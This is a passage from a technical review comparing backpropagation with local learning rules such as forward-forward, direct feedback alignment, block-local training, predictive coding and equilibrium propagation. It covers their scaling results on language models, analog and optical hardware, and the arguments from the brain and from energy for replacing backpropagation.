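Forward-forward training stopped improving at 51 million parameters, even though the largest model was trained on more than twice as much text. Its perplexity was 3.7 times that of backpropagation at the smallest size and 9.2 times at the largest. For local cross-entropy, the ratio grew only from 1.2 to 1.5. Neither method passes errors between layers, so locality alone cannot explain the difference. A forward-forward layer learns only to tell real text from false, whereas cross-entropy compares the correct token with every alternative. The largest model is only as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, so these results don't show how large the ratios would be at the scale of current models.

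### Which improvements let signals cross layers

Chen interprets several of the improvements as partial substitutes for the signal that backpropagation sends between layers, but most of the improvements behind the CIFAR-10 record do not send such a signal. Giving every layer the label provides information about the task but not about the other layers. Adding up the layers' predictions, or training a final classifier on all of them, does not change the hidden weights unless the classifier's error is backpropagated into the hidden layers. Chen's fully connected network does backpropagate this error, so its 63.7 percent on CIFAR-10 is not a strictly local result.

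Some versions pass goodness forward, so that each layer learns to improve a running total instead of its own score. This can lead to free-riding, where a later layer learns little because earlier layers already separate real examples from false ones. Suppose the earlier layers score a real example 3.75 higher than a false one, and a later layer does not yet separate the two. With the simplest settings in Yousefiramandi's formula, the later layer's learning signal is (1 + e⁰) / (1 + e^3.75), or about 5 percent, of what it would be without the running total. Yousefiramandi found ways to restore the signal, and in one network the deepest block then separated real from false examples up to 45 times more strongly. Accuracy changed by less than one point, so free-riding explains little of the accuracy gap with backpropagation.

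Accuracy improves more when the gradient can cross layers. Jiang and colleagues raised their accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 73.0 to 78.2 percent by training layers in blocks of two, and to 84.0 percent with blocks of four. This is block-local training, which researchers have also tried on language models. The backward passes inside each block require weight transport again. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a nine-layer network, AugLocal was the only local method to outperform backpropagation, and it did so slightly. It trains each layer through a helper network about as deep as the rest of the main network.

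Wu and colleagues also varied the block size in a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, keeping goodness as the objective.

| Layers per block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% |
| 2 | 58.1% |
| 3 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 72.2% |
| 6 | 76.2% |
| 12 | 78.7% |
| Backpropagation with the standard loss | 85.7% |

With all 12 layers in one block, the gradient crosses the whole network, and only the objective and some training details differ from ordinary backpropagation. By this measure, blocking the gradient between layers accounts for about 26 points of the 33-point gap between the plain method and backpropagation, and everything else accounts for about 7. The split is approximate because larger blocks also mean fewer separate objectives and optimizers.

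## Results on language models

Nearly every good result on language depends on training in blocks, which also recovered most of the accuracy that forward-forward networks lose on images. Language is a demanding test because the output layer has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, compared with a thousand classes in ImageNet. The networks are transformers, stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a small fully connected network.

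### Why one matched score is not enough

*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a new rule trains a model 25 percent faster than backpropagation but the model ends up 5 percent worse, the comparison does not settle which rule to use, because backpropagation might still do better with 25 percent less compute. Even a tie is weak evidence about how the rules would compare on larger models. Feedback alignment, for example, matched backpropagation on MNIST but failed on ImageNet.

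A compute-optimal curve gives a better answer. Researchers train models of several sizes, record the loss throughout each run, and keep the lowest loss that any run reached with a given amount of compute. For language models these points lie close to a power law:

L(C) = (k C)^α

Here C is the compute, k sets the height of the curve, and the negative exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Two rules can differ in both k and α. If the new rule's curve starts higher, it will reach a lower loss than the other rule with enough compute, but only if its curve falls faster. The loss is measured in nats, and perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20.

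### Direct feedback alignment from 2020 to 2022

In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) tried direct feedback alignment on eight tasks outside image classification. It matched backpropagation on some of them, including training two systems that predict which adverts people will click, but not on language. They trained the first transformers with this method and reported a single score for each. A six-block transformer trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens, reached a perplexity of 52.0, compared with 29.8 for backpropagation.

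That result came from sending the random feedback to the end of each block and using backpropagation inside the block. Sending feedback to every layer within the blocks gave a perplexity of 93.3, and even this version kept some weight transport in the attention layers and in training the input layer. Perplexity stayed above 400 when only the top of the network was trained, so the feedback was clearly helping the lower layers learn. Changes to the optimizer had already lowered the block-level version's perplexity from 95.0 to 52.0, and Launay and colleagues thought that more tuning could close the gap with backpropagation.

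Two years later, Filipovich and colleagues, including Launay, tested that hope. They trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text and tuned the optimizer separately for each learning rule. They also changed the method wherever that helped. They sent the feedback to whole blocks, used backpropagation inside each block, and gave the last block its exact gradient. In the backward pass, they ignored the skip connections and used the slope of a smoother activation function than the one in the forward pass.

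Filipovich and colleagues also counted computation in a way that favoured direct feedback alignment. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations with backpropagation, 2ND each for the forward pass, sending the error back and the weight changes. They counted only 4ND for direct feedback alignment, as if sending the error back took no computation, although backpropagation still ran inside every block.

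| Training method | Fitted exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.071 | 15% |
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.040 | 9% |
| Top layer only | −0.019 | 4% |

Direct feedback alignment did worse at every compute budget, and the gap grew with compute. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute widens the ratio between the two losses by about 7 percent. Filipovich and colleagues then counted only the forward pass, 2ND, toward the method's compute, as if special hardware did the rest. This didn't close the gap, because the curve is so flat that doubling the effective compute lowers the loss by less than 3 percent.

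This is strong evidence against fixed random feedback in transformers, partly because it went against the interests of the four researchers who produced it. They worked at LightOn, a company that had built an optical processor suited to the method. The evidence covers one rule, one architecture and a roughly tenfold range of sizes. It does not cover learned feedback, such as the weight mirrors that nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. The method also keeps little of its original appeal as a model of the brain, because only the signals between blocks avoid the transposed weights.

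### Training a billion-parameter transformer with light

LightOn's optical processor can multiply a list of numbers by a huge random matrix almost instantly, and that multiplication is the central step of direct feedback alignment. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used the processor to train a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters. They rounded each entry of the output error to −1, 0 or 1 and displayed the result on a grid of tiny mirrors. Laser light reflected off the mirrors, passed through a material that scatters light at random, and reached a camera. The scattering performs the multiplication, so nobody needs to know or store the matrix.

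Ordinary processors did everything else, including running the forward pass, computing the weight changes and using backpropagation to carry the optical signal through each block. About 330 million parameters received the optical signal directly, and the last of the 40 blocks received its exact gradient.

The training text was small, about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, or one token for every 900 parameters. The context was limited to 24 tokens because the number of optical projections grows with context length. The model learned to write in the format of a script, with a character's name at the start of each line, but its sentences had little logical connection. Its training loss fell more slowly than with backpropagation. The optical method finished with the lowest loss on unseen dialogue, but only because the faster methods had begun to memorise the training text. The experiment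 shows that the optical signal can train a transformer, but it used too little data for a model this large to show how the method scales.

The run took about 20 hours, compared with about two for backpropagation. The optical processor performs the equivalent of 1,500 trillion operations per second when it uses its full matrix, but a language model of this width uses so little of the matrix that the actual rate was about 6 billion operations per second.

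The processor drew 27 watts, but the computer attached to it drew 474 watts while training and 77 while waiting. At those rates, two hours of backpropagation would use about 0.95 kilowatt-hours. Twenty hours of optical training would use at least 2.1 kilowatt-hours, even if the computer spent the whole time waiting.

Wang and colleagues measured an energy saving on a different network, a fully connected one with 100 layers of 4,200 units. It needed 26.1 joules per training example with backpropagation, 21.6 with direct feedback alignment on a graphics processor and 19.6 with the optics. More than two thirds of the saving therefore came from the learning rule rather than the optics. These figures don't measure the energy needed to reach a given quality, which also depends on the number of examples, and a rule that improves the network less with each example needs more examples.

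### SOLO: local losses at a billion parameters

The language results of autumn 2026 come mostly from methods that drop the broadcast error. Block-local training cuts the transformer into a few large modules and gives each one a small extra network, called a head, that predicts the next token from the module's output. Each module learns from its own head's loss, and no gradient passes between modules. The heads are needed only for training.

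*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) used this approach to train models of up to 2 billion parameters, the first of that size trained from scratch with local losses. Its main change is to the readout, the matrix that turns a network's internal activities into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Earlier methods gave each head its own readout. In SOLO, every head uses a copy of the final module's readout from the previous training step, and only the final module's loss can change that readout. Earlier modules thus get some information about the end of the network, but it comes from past batches of text, so no module has to wait for an error from a later one.

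In a 40-million-parameter model, the average cosine between the local gradients and those from backpropagation was 0.32 with fixed random readouts, 0.52 with a separate learned readout for each head, and 0.70 with the shared readout. Sharing gave no consistent benefit on images. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference between text and images to vocabulary size, since a random readout worked nearly as well as a learned one when there were fewer classes than features.

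All the models had 24 layers and trained on 15 billion tokens. The table gives their perplexity per word on WikiText.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Backpropagation | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 44 | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 12 | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 7.5 | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

With four modules, SOLO's perplexity was 11.2 percent higher than backpropagation's at the smallest size and 6.1 percent higher at the largest. With two modules, the gap narrowed from 3.6 to 3.1 percent. On six standard tests of language understanding, SOLO's average accuracy stayed within one point of backpropagation's at every size.

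The narrowing gap is encouraging, but the models were not each trained on a compute-optimal amount of text. They all saw the same amount, so the largest had far less per parameter than the smallest. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2-billion-parameter model had so little text that even with backpropagation it was only slightly better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The gap might have stayed wider if there had been enough text for both rules to use the extra parameters. The comparison also leaves out the computation that the heads add, which is 11 to 13 percent with two modules.

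SOLO still relies mostly on backpropagation, which runs through all 12 or 6 layers of each module and the two further transformer blocks in the module's head. Yin and colleagues chose large modules because splitting the smallest model into eight would have increased its computation by 89 percent. They want local losses for memory and speed, and don't argue that a brain could learn this way. That would be hard to argue, because copying the readout to every head is itself a form of weight transport.

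### What the blocks lose by training separately

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (October 2026), Moon, Zaheer and colleagues measured how much block-local training raises the loss when the amount of text is matched to the size of the model. They trained transformers of about 125 million and 400 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, or 2.7 billion and 7.5 billion tokens. Each head had its own readout. Backpropagation reached losses of 2.771 and 2.418 nats, and the table shows how much higher the loss was when the blocks were trained separately.

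| Design of the heads | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| Transformer block | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| Transformer block, first head predicts two tokens | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

The gap more than doubled in every case when the number of blocks rose from two to four. With four blocks, larger models had a smaller gap, as in SOLO, but with two blocks the gap grew slightly with model size for two of the three designs. A gap of 0.062 nats means about 6 percent higher perplexity. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration once and estimated the random variation between runs at about 0.0025 nats, so most of these differences are real, though some of the changes with model size are small.

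The losses of the individual blocks suggest where the gap comes from. In the 125-million-parameter model with four blocks, all four had nearly the same loss throughout training, so the later blocks improved little on the first block's next-token predictions. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia". A block's own loss rewards features that immediately help its own head, but not information that only a later block could use, while backpropagation rewards both.

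Training the first head to predict both the next token and the one after it helped, perhaps because it made the first block keep more information about upcoming tokens. Training every head this way was worse than training none of them this way, by 0.086 nats in the larger model. Blocks closer to the output have fewer layers after them to use the extra information, and the harder prediction interferes with predicting the next token.

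These comparisons also leave out the compute used by the heads. In the best four-block design, the heads added 97 percent to the training compute at 125 million parameters and 48 percent at 400 million. The two backpropagation runs give a rough scaling exponent for loss against compute of about −0.06 to −0.07, close to the one Filipovich and colleagues found. At that rate, 48 percent more compute would lower backpropagation's loss by about 0.06 nats, so with equal compute the gap of 0.062 would roughly double. The heads should add proportionally less compute in bigger models, because most of it goes to the readout, and the vocabulary doesn't grow with the rest of the network.

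Moon and colleagues' method, like SOLO, uses backpropagation inside each block, in this case through three to twelve layers. They want to train one model across many weakly connected computers, and they don't propose the method as an account of learning in the brain.

### A predictive-coding transformer

Predictive coding had hardly been used for language until Salvatori and Forasassi (November 2026) trained a small transformer with it in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*. The error can fade on its way back through many layers, so they use a single transformer block and feed its output back into its input. The error then has to cross only three sets of activities, and the network gets its depth from going round the loop many times.

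The simplest loop is a single unit that receives an input of 1 plus its own activity times a weight of 0.5. Starting from zero, its activity goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually settles at 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Each trip round the loop acts like one more layer with the same weight. Once the unit has settled, its activity equals its prediction, so the energy is zero.

Salvatori and Forasassi train the loop with equilibrium propagation. Suppose the target is 3. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 would raise the settled activity from 2 to about 2.04, an increase about four times the change in the weight. The activity is 1 too low, so the correct weight change is +4 before applying the learning rate. A nudge of strength 0.001 toward the target moves the activity to 2.004 and leaves a prediction error of 0.00199. Multiplying this activity by the error and dividing by the nudge strength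 gives +3.99.

Salvatori and Forasassi proved that this also works for larger loops, as the nudge shrinks to zero, if every step round the loop brings different activities closer together. A weight of 1.2 would break this condition, and the activity of the unit above would grow without limit. To meet the condition, they cap the size of the weight matrices in the loop.

The model had 8.7 million parameters and a context of 128 tokens. Salvatori and Forasassi trained it on 48.1 million tokens from each of TinyStories (a collection of very simple stories) and WikiText-103. For comparison, they trained the same looped network as a deep equilibrium model, which calculates the gradient directly from the equation for the settled state.

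| Data | Predictive coding | Deep equilibrium model |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 12.96 | 13.33 |
| WikiText-103 | 110.83 | 112.59 |

The perplexities are about equal, so the nudge gave a good enough gradient for this network. The experiment used only one size of model and did not include an ordinary transformer for comparison, so the result doesn't show how predictive coding scales on language. The WikiText figure isn't comparable with the 29.8 that Launay and colleagues reported for backpropagation, because they used a different vocabulary and more text.

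The rule was also less local in practice. Letting the activities settle after the nudge was too slow in a transformer, so Salvatori and Forasassi calculated where they would settle, using 150 steps of a numerical solver for each update on TinyStories and 400 on WikiText-103. The solver uses information about how the energy curves across the whole network, which software computes with the same kind of differentiation as backpropagation. Even without the solver, the error would pass through the attention layer and the fully connected layers using their exact transposed derivatives. Salvatori and Forasassi have in mind a physical circuit, which might settle by itself and need no solver. But the experiment doesn't make it any more likely that a brain learns language this way.

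### A test for overturning the scaling gap

Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that only backpropagation and its close relatives work at the largest scales. To change that conclusion, they write, a strictly local rule would have to match backpropagation on full-size ImageNet, or on a GPT-type language model, with comparable training compute. They found no such result in a literature search that ended in June 2026.

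None of the later results described here passes. SOLO comes closest on performance, and its 2 billion parameters are arguably enough, since the largest GPT-2 had fewer. But its perplexity is still 3 to 6 percent higher than backpropagation's, and errors travel through many layers inside each module. The block-local models of Moon and colleagues fail for the same reasons. The predictive-coding transformer fails because it spreads an output error around its loop and is far too small. The equilibrium propagation network that came close to backpropagation on ImageNet also fails, because it relies on the output error and took far longer to train.

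The test leaves some room for interpretation, because Al Mubasher and Awad don't say how close counts as a match or how large a GPT-type model has to be. A more lenient reader might also count a method as local if no error crosses between modules. By that standard SOLO nearly passes, but so would a network split in half, with each half trained entirely by backpropagation.

Shrinking the modules to a single layer would remove most of this ambiguity. But in tests by Wu and colleagues, transformers trained that way had higher perplexities than those trained with backpropagation, and the ratio between the two grew with model size.

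## The reasons given for replacing backpropagation

Backpropagation still trains the best language models, so accuracy on current benchmarks gives engineers no reason to replace it. People who want to replace it point instead to the example of the brain, the energy that training uses, the memory and waiting time that backpropagation requires, and the prospect of systems that keep learning after deployment. Some of these reasons, if they hold, support a new learning rule, while others support only a small change to backpropagation.

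### The argument from the brain

The simplest version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains are generally intelligent.
2. Brains do not learn by backpropagation.
3. Therefore, systems trained by backpropagation will fall short of general intelligence.

The second premise is uncertain, since Lillicrap and colleagues think the cortex may approximate backpropagation. But even if both premises were true, they would show only that some other method can produce general intelligence, not that backpropagation can't. The same reasoning would prove that no computer chip can be intelligent, because brains contain no chips. The argument also needs the premise that only the brain's learning rule, or something close to it, can produce general intelligence, and a single example of intelligence cannot establish that. In 2023, Beren Millidge called the brain an existence proof that something other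 than backpropagation can train deep networks. This more modest conclusion does follow if the second premise is true.

A stronger version starts from what people do better than machines. In 2021 Bengio told Quanta Magazine that brains "generalize and learn better and faster" than the best AI systems. Etter adds that standard deep learning models struggle to accumulate knowledge incrementally. One cause is interference between old and new learning, called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. The argument then becomes:

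1. People learn from fewer examples than networks trained by backpropagation, and they learn new things without losing old ones.
2. The learning rule causes this difference.
3. General intelligence requires both abilities.

Hinton disputed the first premise in an October panel discussion at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that started out knowing nothing. A large language model has already learned a great deal, and he argued that the difference is much smaller when it and the undergraduate each get a few examples of a new task. But the model's earlier training still takes trillions of tokens, far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. A child also learns from sight and touch, though, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so comparing word counts doesn't settle the question.

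There is little evidence for the second premise. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes one way in which brains learn quickly. But backpropagation can also learn a single example in one step, as it nearly did in the worked network with a learning rate of 0.2. It is harder to do this without spoiling the network's answers to other inputs. Brains may manage that partly by replaying past experiences at rest, one of the mechanisms that Etter reviews. Engineers can add replay to a network trained by backpropagation by mixing old examples with the new ones.

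Recent AI progress counts against the third premise. By late 2026, models trained by backpropagation had proved famous conjectures in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whatever these models lack has not kept them from expert work in mathematics and software. The argument may still apply to other abilities, such as learning a job over several months or handling unfamiliar objects.

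Hinton now doubts that the brain has the better algorithm. In an interview for Universities Canada's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called the brain's learning algorithm "pretty good" but "possibly not as good" as the one used for deep networks. He told the CBMM panel that for 50 years he had expected AI to work better if it were more like the brain, but that he no longer really believed this. He now believed that digital systems trained by backpropagation are probably a better form of intelligence, but could not evolve because they use so much energy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with much of this on the same panel, although he still saw room for neuroscience's ideas about memory.

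Hinton's change of mind is notable because it went against decades of his own work. He pointed out that language models store more knowledge in fewer connections than brains do. But the models are also trained on far more text than any person reads, so this comparison, like the argument from the brain, doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. Experiments that do isolate it train the same network on the same data with different rules. Backpropagation has usually done better in these experiments, with exceptions mainly in small networks.

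### Energy and circuits that settle by themselves

The argument from energy is more specific:

1. Much of the energy used in training goes into moving numbers between memory and processors.
2. A circuit can avoid this cost if it stores each weight where it uses it and lets physics find the activities.
3. Such a circuit cannot easily run backpropagation, but it can run a local rule.

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) support the first premise in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, noting that fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take orders of magnitude more energy than multiplying it and adding the result.

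In support of the third premise, Hinton told Universities Canada that backpropagation only works if a network has a perfect model of itself. Analog hardware computes with continuous quantities such as voltages, and no two analog devices are exactly alike, so nobody knows the true strength of every connection. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) adds that on memristors, which are resistors that retain their setting, backpropagation typically needs different circuits for its forward and backward passes, as well as conversions between analog and digital signals that use a lot of energy. Equilibrium propagation avoids both the separate circuits and the conversions.

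Two resistors are enough to show how a circuit can learn. Connect them in series between an input at 1 volt and a ground at 0 volts, and read the output between them. If they conduct equally well, the output settles at 0.5 volts, the value at which the pair dissipates the least power. Now suppose the target is higher, and a clamp holds the output at 0.51 volts. The voltage across the first resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.49 and the voltage across the second rises from 0.5 to 0.51. In coupled learning, the relative of equilibrium propagation that uses a partial clamp, each resistor changes its conductance by

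change in conductance = η × (free voltage² − clamped voltage²)

This gives +0.0099 for the first resistor and −0.0101 for the second, before multiplying by the learning rate. Each value depends only on that resistor's own voltages. The first resistor then conducts better and the second worse, so the free output rises.

#### What researchers have built

Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, built a circuit of this kind from 32 adjustable elements, with transistors as the resistors. Two copies of the circuit, one free and one clamped, run side by side and share their settings, so the circuit doesn't have to store the result of an earlier phase. In about five seconds of training, it learned XOR, which is true only when its two inputs differ and which no linear network can compute. Once trained, it settles in about a microsecond and dissipates picojoules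 (trillionths of a joule) in each transistor, not counting the energy used in training. Very small nudges gave too weak a signal, so Dillavou and colleagues moved the clamped output half or all of the way to the target. No theorem guarantees that the changes in settings produced by such large nudges follow the gradient.

Other groups have used existing machines for equilibrium propagation. Laydevant, Marković and Grollier (2023), in *Training an Ising Machine with Equilibrium Propagation*, used a D-Wave quantum annealer, a device that searches for low-energy arrangements of thousands of two-state elements. Vanden Abeele, Veraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Implementation of Equilibrium Propagation Using Spatial Photonic Ising Machines*, measured most of a network's energy with laser light.

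| Hardware | Size of the physical network | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor circuit | 32 adjustable elements | XOR, and a curve through eight points | Learned both | Dillavou and colleagues |
| D-Wave annealer | 120 hidden and 40 output units | MNIST digits, 1,000 training images | 88.8% | Laydevant and colleagues |
| Laser and light modulator | 8 units | Three varieties of wine, from 13 measurements | 89.7% | Vanden Abeele and colleagues |

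Computers did much of the computation in the last two experiments. In the D-Wave experiment, a digital processor calculated the weight changes and multiplied each image by the first weight matrix, which held about 94,000 of the network's 99,000 weights. The laser experiment took about three hours for four passes through a very small dataset, and noise kept its accuracy well below the 98.2 percent reached in simulation. Researchers have also trained memristor and elastic networks, but Kerjan and colleagues describe all such demonstrations as being at "very small scales".

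According to Pandey and colleagues, the largest nonlinear circuit that learned in this way had 32 transistors as of November 2026. They therefore simulated larger ones, using a manufacturer's model of a real transistor. A circuit with 1,247 transistors classified 98.1 percent of small images of digits correctly, compared with about 96 percent for linear classifiers. Another, with 13,664 transistors, learned to generate sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens. At its most conservative setting, every sentence was grammatical, and 57 percent did not appear in the training text.

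These results show that the rule can adjust thousands of imperfect transistors together, but they are weak evidence about deep networks. In both circuits, every transistor connects an input directly to an output. Without hidden units, training never has to work out how much an early weight contributed to an error. A smaller circuit for classifying radar signals did have five hidden nodes, but the settings of the transistors leading into them moved by only about 5 millivolts on average, compared with 238 to 867 millivolts for the groups of transistors attached to the outputs. The language circuit also received tokens already processed by SciBERT, a language model trained by backpropagation.

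#### Predictive coding as a chip design

*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a digital chip with a separate small processor for every neuron. Each processor stores its own weights and handles its connections one at a time, while all the processors run at once. If every layer has n neurons, an update takes clock cycles proportional to n, whereas a single processor working through all the connections would need cycles proportional to n².

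This advantage comes from having n processors per layer instead of one. The total number of operations is about the same, and backpropagation would also speed up if every neuron had its own processor. A graphics processor already performs many multiplications at once. Oh's count also covers only one step of relaxation, and an error takes at least one step to cross each layer. Wiring is another obstacle, since by Oh's figures a neuron with 1,000 neighbours on each side would need at least 4,000 connections. Oh completed a layout for a small network, but tested learning only in software, on five regression problems, and measured the error on the training points.

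#### How much energy would this save?

*Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) cites a projection that resistive networks could use ten thousand times less energy. No physical demonstration described here has tested this projection by training a useful network to the accuracy it would reach on a graphics processor and comparing the energy used. The optical processor that trained a billion-parameter transformer took ten times as long as backpropagation.

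The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Vanden Abeele and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have run backpropagation inside optical hardware, although this requires sending light in both directions and measuring its phase precisely. An analog chip that only runs a trained model also doesn't need to learn. Dillavou and colleagues note that engineers typically train such hardware by gradient descent, which needs a very accurate model of the device because small errors build up from layer to layer. If a model uses most of its energy after training, such a chip could save much of that energy without a new learning rule.

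### Mortal computation

Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for learning that depends on one particular device. An ordinary computer keeps software separate from hardware so that the same weights give the same answers on any machine, but this requires precise manufacturing and a lot of power. A cheaper analog device could have irregular components if its learning rule adapted the weights to them. But the learned knowledge would be lost when the device stopped working, as Hinton noted in the abstract of a lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

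Suppose two chips run the network from the worked example, with w2 set to 2 on both. Small flaws in the chips make the actual weight 2.2 on the first and 1.8 on the second. If the first chip learns only by adjusting w1, it reaches the target of 2 when w1 is 0.909. The same settings on the second chip give an output of 0.909 × 1.8 = 1.64.

To pass on what it has learned, the first chip would have to teach the second to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Thousands of copies of a digital model can instead each train on different data and average their weight changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data. According to the announcement for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, this makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He also wrote in the 2023 abstract that backpropagation scales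 much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. These points led him to think that digital computation may soon surpass biological intelligence, despite the energy it uses.

Local learning does not always make weights mortal, however. Pandey and colleagues tested the settings from their trained digit circuit on simulated circuits with randomly different transistors. Accuracy barely fell until the differences were more than ten times their usual size. The settings learned by this circuit would therefore work on another chip, though errors might build up in a deeper circuit. Oh also calls his design mortal, meaning that the learning rule is built into the hardware. But his processors are digital, so another chip of the same design could use the same weights if someone read them out.

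### Parallel training and memory

Innocenti also criticizes backpropagation for the memory it needs to store activities and for update locking, which makes each layer wait for errors from later layers before it can update. The forward-forward algorithm and block-local training can reduce both problems. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation do not save time on today's processors, because relaxation takes longer than the backward pass it replaces.

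Engineers have already reduced backpropagation's memory use and waiting time. In Chen's memory audit, backpropagation with smaller batches needed less memory than forward-forward training. Engineers reduce waiting by spreading the layers over several processors and sending each batch through in small pieces, so that the processors work on different pieces at once. With eight processors and 64 pieces, each processor is idle for 7 of every 71 time steps, or about 10 percent of the time.

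A local rule could therefore save at most about 10 percent of the training time in this example, and it would have to do so without making the model worse. Making up the loss in quality in Moon and colleagues' four-block models would take roughly 50 percent more compute, far more than the saving. The saving could outweigh the loss when slow connections link the machines, the case Moon and colleagues had in mind. Even then, the remedy is to cut the backward pass in a few places, which does not require a rule that a brain could use.

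Analog circuits also lose the parallelism of batch training. A graphics processor handles many training examples at once and averages their gradients. Pandey and colleagues simulated circuits that learn from one example at a time, and they describe averaging across examples within the hardware as an open challenge.

### Learning online from few examples

Oh argues that a robot trained on dry ground should adjust its weights as it walks if it later has to cross ice, and that hardware with local learning would suit this because it can keep working while it trains. His chip uses a form of predictive coding that updates activities and weights in the same cycle, with no controller to switch between phases. Dillavou's circuit gives the idea some physical support because it can learn a new task in seconds.

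There is evidence that the learning rule itself can help, not only the hardware. Song and colleagues found that predictive coding did better than backpropagation when small networks learned from one image at a time or alternated between tasks. But Innocenti, reviewing predictive coding's claimed advantages in 2025, wrote that they "have not been consistently observed". Oh did not test a robot or any change in conditions, so his case for online learning depends on the earlier results.

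Backpropagation does not require large batches or a separate training period. A robot with enough computing power could run it after every step, and cheaper hardware would make such frequent updates easier under any learning rule. Frequent updates are also risky under any rule, because a few minutes on ice might spoil what the robot had learned about dry ground. A convincing test would train one network with backpropagation and another with the alternative rule, both at a realistic size, on the same changing stream of data and with the same replay of old examples. It would measure what each network forgot as well as what it learned.

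Language models can also adapt without changing any weights, by picking up a task from a few examples in their input, but they keep what they learn only while the examples stay in the input. A local rule would have to do better than this combination of fixed weights and temporary memory, not just better than a network that cannot adapt at all.

### When the hardware might arrive

In 2023 Millidge predicted that AI would eventually run on algorithms like predictive coding and brain-like hardware, because they use less energy. But he expected artificial general intelligence to come first, because he thought existing methods could be scaled up at least a hundredfold without any advance in hardware, and graphics processors were still improving quickly. For this reason, he had stopped working on predictive coding and turned to AI safety.

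Events since then mostly support him. Models trained by backpropagation have improved enormously, while the largest nonlinear circuit that learns by itself still had 32 transistors in late 2026, the same number as in 2023.

The main argument against his forecast is that this slow progress may reflect a lack of investment. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* repeats the argument that backpropagation won a "hardware lottery", succeeding because it happened to suit the available chips. Innocenti thinks local rules may become practical at large scale only on non-digital hardware. If so, the problem is circular, because companies are unlikely to pay for such hardware until the rules have worked at scale. A large investment could solve this, particularly if electricity became the main limit on AI. Hardware cannot explain all of backpropagation's lead, though, because direct feedback alignment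 fell behind even when Filipovich and colleagues assumed ideal hardware for it.

Millidge's forecast also matters less for small devices. Pandey and colleagues suggest using their circuits in cameras, biological sensors and robot controllers, where the signals are already analog and a few thousand transistors might be enough. Such products would not have to compete with large language models, so they could appear much sooner. Block-local training needs no new hardware. The most capable general models, however, look unlikely to switch to analog hardware before advanced AI arrives. Advanced AI might speed up the design of analog chips, but the switch would still come after advanced AI, as Millidge forecasts.

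## Whether the learning rule changes what a network represents

If engineers adopt another learning rule, the networks it trains might contain different features from today's networks. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or group of units responds to. Rules that compute the exact gradient cannot cause this difference. Most other rules lead to different weights, but different weights do not always mean different features. For example, if both weights in the network from the worked example change sign, every output stays the same, and the hidden unit carries the same information with its sign reversed.

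### How to compare two networks

Two networks rarely keep the same feature in the same unit, so researchers compare whole layers. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith, Hinton and others applied to neural networks in 2019. Show both networks the same images and record each layer's activities in a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Subtract each column's average, and call the two tables X and Y. Then

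CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one layer vary together with the units of the other, and the denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The two versions of the worked network score exactly 1 on any varied set of inputs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can also compare a network with a brain, without matching units to neurons. For every pair of images, it measures how different the two activity patterns are within each system, usually as 1 minus their correlation. With 720 images there are 258,840 pairs. The score is the rank correlation between the network's list of differences and the brain's. It is high if the images that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain.

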